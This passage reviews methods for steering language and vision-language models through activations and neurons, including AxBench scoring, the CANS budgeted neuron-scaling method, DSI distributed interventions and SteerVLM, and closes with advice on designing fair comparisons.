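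*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) points out that the slope can also miss the effect of changing the prompt. If m = 2λ under one prompt and m = 2λ − 4 under another, the slope is 2 in both cases. But the model favors the target answer at any strength above 0 under the first prompt, and only above 2 under the second, which is beyond the strongest setting Tan and colleagues used. The same paper notes that Tan and colleagues repeated their analysis with other ranges of strength and found similar trends, so their overall conclusions probably don't depend on the seven strengths they chose.

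An easy way to reduce these problems is to report more than the slope. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also reports the size of the effect and the share of inputs for which steering works in the wrong direction.

The slope is still in use. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to predict it before anyone steers the model. Their best predictor compares the distance between the average activity for the two kinds of answer, ‖μ‖, with the spread of activity within each kind:

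signal-to-noise ratio = ‖μ‖² / (variance of one kind + variance of the other)

Across six models and 38 datasets, the correlation between this ratio and the slope was 0.76. An experimenter could therefore discard some unpromising vectors with little computation. But the test used only multiple-choice questions, and a vector with a high ratio might still make free-form text less fluent.

### Combining concept, instruction and fluency

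The second score grades free-form answers to ordinary requests. It comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, the benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning beat steering. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for concept (c), instruction following (i) and fluency (f), and the final score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. The table gives an example in which an experimenter steers a model towards cats while a user asks how to boil an egg.

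| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe that mentions keeping the cat away from the stove | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A recipe that turns into a story about a cat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| "Cat" repeated many times | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| A good recipe with no cat | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

Because the score is a harmonic mean, a method can't make up for nonsensical output by expressing the concept strongly. But the last two answers get the same score even though one needs weaker steering and the other needs stronger steering, so a reader needs the three separate ratings to tell them apart.

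Under this formula, any answer without a zero rating scores at least 1, so the share of such answers can't be higher than the average score. Answers steered with SAE neurons averaged 0.165, so at least 83.5% of them had a zero rating for concept, instruction or fluency.

Stronger steering lowered the instruction ratings, but the concept ratings in later layers mostly kept rising, so a score that counted only the concept would have favoured the strongest steering there. Wu and colleagues instead tried 14 strengths for each concept, used five requests to choose the best one, and tested it on five others.

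The next table gives each model's scores, averaged over two layers. LoRA and LoReFT are lightweight fine-tuning methods. ReFT-r1 trains a single direction for each concept from labelled examples.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE neuron | 0.16 | 0.17 |

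Prompting improved greatly with the larger model, but SAE steering did not, so the gap between them may be wider in models that follow instructions better than these two.

The benchmark favoured the SAEs by taking its concepts from their own automatic labels, so every concept supposedly had a matching neuron, but many of those labels were poor. Wu and colleagues tried to correct for this by choosing the neuron that best detected each concept in labelled examples. The chance that the chosen neuron responded more strongly to a text with the concept than to one without it rose from 69.5% to 91.7%, yet the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Kulkarni and colleagues found the same gap in LLaVA between recognising a concept and controlling it.

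In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought SAE steering close to the LoRA score on Gemma-2-9B by selecting neurons differently. They labelled SAE neurons using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. They looked for neurons that were often active in posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and rarely active in others. They then removed neurons that scored low on an estimate of steering ability and kept the 50 best neuron-tag matches.

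Jørgensen and Hansen say that they also chose the strength separately for each neuron, whereas Wu and colleagues used one value for all. However, the *AxBench* paper describes choosing a strength for every concept, so this difference probably doesn't explain the improvement. The choice of what to test is a more likely explanation. Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and needed a neuron for each one, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the matches that their own method rated highly. Their result shows that an SAE contains some neurons that steer well, but not that a user who wants a particular concept will find one for it.

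### Dividing a limited amount of change among neurons

The slope and the harmonic mean grade an edit after someone has chosen it. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, include the expected damage in the choice itself. Their method multiplies the activation of every native neuron in a language model by its own factor. Write Δⱼ for the change in neuron j's factor, so that 0 leaves the neuron alone and 0.5 makes its activation half as large again. The method needs two estimates for each neuron:

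- The benefit gⱼ is how quickly the target behaviour improves as Δⱼ increases. The researchers measure it through the log-probability of chosen words, such as the words that signal a refusal.
- The cost cⱼ is how strongly the same change disturbs the model's word probabilities on general text.

The researchers measure the disturbance with the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed and can't go below zero. Its curve is therefore flat at that point, and for small changes it grows with the square of Δⱼ. The task is to maximise the total benefit within a budget ε:

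maximise g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + … + gₙΔₙ

subject to ½ (c₁Δ₁² + c₂Δ₂² + … + cₙΔₙ²) ≤ ε

At the best solution, moving a little of the budget from one neuron to another can't help. Every neuron must therefore offer the same extra benefit for each extra unit of cost. A slight increase in Δⱼ adds benefit at the rate gⱼ and cost at the rate cⱼΔⱼ, so the ratio gⱼ / (cⱼΔⱼ) must be equal for all neurons. This means that

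Δⱼ = t × gⱼ / cⱼ

where t is the same for every neuron. Substituting this into the budget gives

t = √(2ε / (g₁²/c₁ + g₂²/c₂ + … + gₙ²/cₙ))

Suppose neuron A has a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, neuron B has a benefit of 4 and a cost of 16, and the budget is 0.1. Then t = √(0.2 / (4 + 1)) = 0.2, so A's factor rises by 0.2 × 2/1 = 0.40 and B's by 0.2 × 4/16 = 0.05. The table compares this solution with three simpler rules that use the same budget.

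| Rule | Change in A | Change in B | Estimated benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best solution | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Change only A | 0.45 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Same change for both | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Change only B, which has the larger benefit | 0 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

Ranking neurons by benefit alone would pick B and produce less than half of the possible gain. The formula also gives the direction of the change. If gⱼ is negative, Δⱼ is too, so CANS weakens neurons that work against the target. The importance score in HONES does not indicate direction, although HONES can learn it later when fitting its multipliers. HONES also calculates its KL penalty on the task being improved, while CANS uses text unrelated to the target.

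The researchers limited most factors to between 0.25 and 1.75, then multiplied the neurons' output weights by them. The edit therefore adds no computation when the model runs, but it stays in place until someone restores the old weights.

### What CANS achieved

Wu, Xie and colleagues tested the method on harmful answers, toxic text and false answers. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of bad outputs, followed by general capability, which is the average of three benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. The "one factor" method picks neurons by estimated benefit and scales them all by the same factor.

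| Model and behaviour | Unmodified | Fine-tuning | One factor | CANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, harmful answers | 14.0 / 68.9 | 2.8 / 65.1 | 1.3 / 60.3 | 1.0 / 65.3 |
| Llama 2, toxic text | 37.3 / 36.5 | 17.8 / 34.6 | 17.0 / 36.2 | 16.5 / 37.9 |
| Llama 3.1, false answers | 17.8 / 73.1 | 12.0 / 71.5 | 3.3 / 68.8 | 0.8 / 73.0 |
| Qwen3, harmful answers | 15.5 / 74.5 | 8.0 / 74.1 | 1.5 / 71.6 | 1.8 / 73.4 |
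| Qwen3, toxic text | 19.2 / 74.5 | 4.5 / 73.9 | 4.3 / 72.8 | 1.0 / 75.0 |
| Qwen3, false answers | 32.5 / 74.8 | 28.8 / 73.5 | 30.0 / 74.4 | 29.8 / 74.9 |

CANS kept more capability than the single factor in all six tests and reduced bad outputs about as much or more. This suggests that considering each neuron separately helps. The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the cost estimate, because CANS also changes every neuron and gives each its own factor. Testing a version with separate factors and equal costs would isolate the estimate's effect.

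The comparison with other steering methods is less informative, because the researchers report each method at the setting with the fewest bad outputs. One of these methods, AurA, reduced harmful answers from Llama 3 to zero, but the model's capability score fell to 12.3. A model that has lost most of its abilities gives few harmful answers, and a weaker setting of AurA might have been more useful. Comparing the methods at equal capability would avoid this problem.

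The fall in false answers from Llama 3.1 also needs a second measure, because the model might have become more accurate or might have declined to answer more often. "I don't know" counts as a truthful answer, and it is one of the published examples of answers that CANS promotes. Captioning models can similarly improve their CHAIR scores by mentioning fewer objects.

CANS adds up the disturbance from each neuron as if the neurons didn't interact. In the example above, the estimated disturbance from changing A and B totals 0.1. If the two neurons disturb the same words, the true total could be as high as 0.18, and if their effects largely cancel, as low as 0.02. The researchers acknowledge this limit and accept it because storing an interaction for every pair of neurons would take too much memory.

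### Searching for neurons that work together

*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) accounts for interactions between neurons by testing them together. Its method, DSI, adds a chosen amount to a small set of units spread over many layers. The paper calls these units neurons, but they are individual coordinates of the attention heads' outputs, not neurons in feed-forward blocks.

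The method starts with two sets of prompts, one with ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into French, and one with none. For each unit, the researchers multiply the difference in average activation between the two sets by an estimate of the unit's effect on the correct answer. They select the units with the largest products, then repeatedly adjust which units to change and by how much, measuring the combined effect of the selected units each time.

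A test on Llama 3.2 shows why the adjustment matters. Some of the 16 units with the highest estimated benefit for translation lowered the score of the correct word. When the researchers changed two units at once, the best result sometimes required a different strength for each.

DSI was tested on 12 simple tasks. Six require an answer already in the prompt, such as picking the fruit from a list, and six require a new word, such as a capital city. The table gives average accuracy without examples in the prompt. Function vectors, an older method, add one vector to the residual stream, and the table shows their accuracy at their best layer.

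| Method | New word: Llama 3.2 | New word: Qwen3 | Word in prompt: Llama 3.2 | Word in prompt: Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2% | 4% | 28% | 3% |
| Function vector | 57% | 33% | 63% | 43% |
| 64 units, no adjustment | 66% | 53% | 73% | 65% |
| 64 units, DSI | 89% | 87% | 98% | 98% |

The 64 units are less than 0.1% of those available. Spreading the selected units over several layers helped most when the set was small. With 64 or more, units from a single layer could also work well.

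These scores measure only whether the model performs the chosen task. An intervention that made the model translate every word into French would get a perfect translation score, regardless of how it affected other requests. The researchers' test on AxBench partly addresses this because it also rates instruction following and fluency. On AxBench, DSI performed about as well as recent trained steering vectors when it changed as many units as the residual stream has coordinates, and nearly as well when it changed 1,024 units.

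The AxBench test also shows that a unit can be useful for steering toward a concept without representing that concept specifically. Ernst and colleagues examined 150 concepts that they had steered successfully in Gemma-2-9B, using 256 units for each concept. They found 81 units that were used in more than 80% of these interventions, although the concepts ranged from grammar to personal relationships. Those units probably help the model express many concepts, so it would be wrong to call one a baseball neuron because it appeared in the set for "baseball".

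Both teams tested their methods only on language models. CANS could in principle use pictures with questions in place of its general text, since a vision-language model also produces word probabilities. A robot would need a different measure of preserved quality, because small changes in each movement can add up and make it fail the task.

### What neuron steering has to beat in multimodal models

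The language-model results suggest comparing neuron steering with prompting, fine-tuning and trained steering methods, all of which have multimodal versions. *SteerVLM* (Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small module that adjusts the activity of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model while LLaVA's own weights stay fixed. The module has 0.14% as many parameters as LLaVA.

A user gives the module two short statements, such as "Bright colors are energizing" as the target and "Bright colors are overwhelming" as its opposite. At each word, the module compares LLaVA's current activity with its activity for the two statements. It then calculates an adjustment for every coordinate and, separately, how much of that adjustment to apply. The same module works at many layers, and the user doesn't have to collect examples for each new topic.

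The researchers trained SteerVLM on picture descriptions and stories that a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had written to express the target statements. They tested it on five new topics with 20 examples each, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. SteerVLM averaged 0.71, and the best older method, a difference-in-means vector, averaged 0.57. Most of the advantage came from two topics. On the other three, SteerVLM beat the best older method by only 0.03 to 0.04. People also rated answers on two topics without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred SteerVLM by 7.1 to 6.2 out of 10.

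In a larger test with 384 examples, SteerVLM scored 0.78 and a plain prompt scored 0.57. Adding a worked example lowered the prompt's score to 0.35, so the prompts may not have suited the model. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, also generated SteerVLM's training answers, so its scores may be biased towards their style.

Siyakumar and colleagues also used the module to reduce false answers about objects. On a version of POPE, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 86.4% and F1 from 85.5 to 86.8. The difference-in-means vector lowered accuracy to 56.2%, with an F1 of 69.5. A model that always answers "yes" would get 50% accuracy and an F1 of about 67, so the vector had nearly stopped LLaVA from using the picture. The vector's strength seems to have been badly chosen, so this result is little evidence of how well the older method could work at a better setting.

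Steering vectors derived from text are an alternative to changing neurons, and they need no training pictures. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs, differences in means and simple classifiers to compute directions from a model's text-only language backbone, then applied them to the multimodal model built on it. The difference in means raised accuracy on CV-Bench by up to 7.3% for spatial relations and 3.3% for counting. On counting questions from CLEVR, a dataset of simple rendered scenes, the largest gain was 34.2%. These are the best gains, not averages, so they don't show what a new user should expect. Still, a neuron method said to improve spatial reasoning should outperform these vectors.

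SteerVLM does not include native neurons or SAE neurons in its comparison. Other multimodal experiments have compared neuron steering with a simple alternative, with mixed results. Steering SAE neurons interfered less with LLaVA's prompt than difference-in-means vectors did, but on robot arms, steering neurons worked better than prompting in one study and worse in another. None of these experiments compares neuron steering with both a carefully tuned prompt and a trained module on the same concepts.

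### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to cover a range of steering strengths, because testing each method at only one strength can reverse the ranking. The table shows two imaginary methods at three strengths.

| | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A: concept appears | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Method A: prompt followed | 95% | 85% | 60% |
| Method B: concept appears | 25% | 45% | 75% |
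| Method B: prompt followed | 95% | 85% | 45% |

Method A inserts the concept more often than method B when both follow the prompt equally well, although B looks better when each method runs at full strength. The experimenter should also report how many individual inputs moved in the wrong direction at each strength.

The test needs several sets of random neurons from the same layers, changed by a similar amount. If the intervention scales activations, the random neurons must also have similar activations to the chosen ones, because multiplying an inactive neuron has no effect. SAE experiments also need a control SAE whose directions have barely moved from their random starting values. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs like this that still scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. If the control SAE steers nearly as well as the trained one, the experimenter can't attribute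 the result to concepts learned in training.

Researchers should tune the prompt as much as the steering strength. They should also test prompting and steering together, because someone with a good prompt needs to know whether steering adds anything. Whenever the steered model includes an SAE, the unsteered model used for comparison must include it too.

Side effects should be measured at the same settings that produced the reported control. General benchmarks are useful, but the test should also include concepts close to the target and give a separate result for each, because an average over many objects can look good even when removing cats also removes every dog.

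Finally, the experimenter needs separate data for choosing neurons, choosing the strength and measuring the result. Suppose 14 strengths all have a true success rate of 50%, and an experimenter tries each one on 20 independent examples. The best score will average about 69% by luck alone. On new examples, the chosen strength would average 50%. For vision-language models, the new data should include new pictures as well as new questions. For robots, it should include familiar objects in new places, because otherwise a robot that has only learned where an object usually stands will appear to recognise it.
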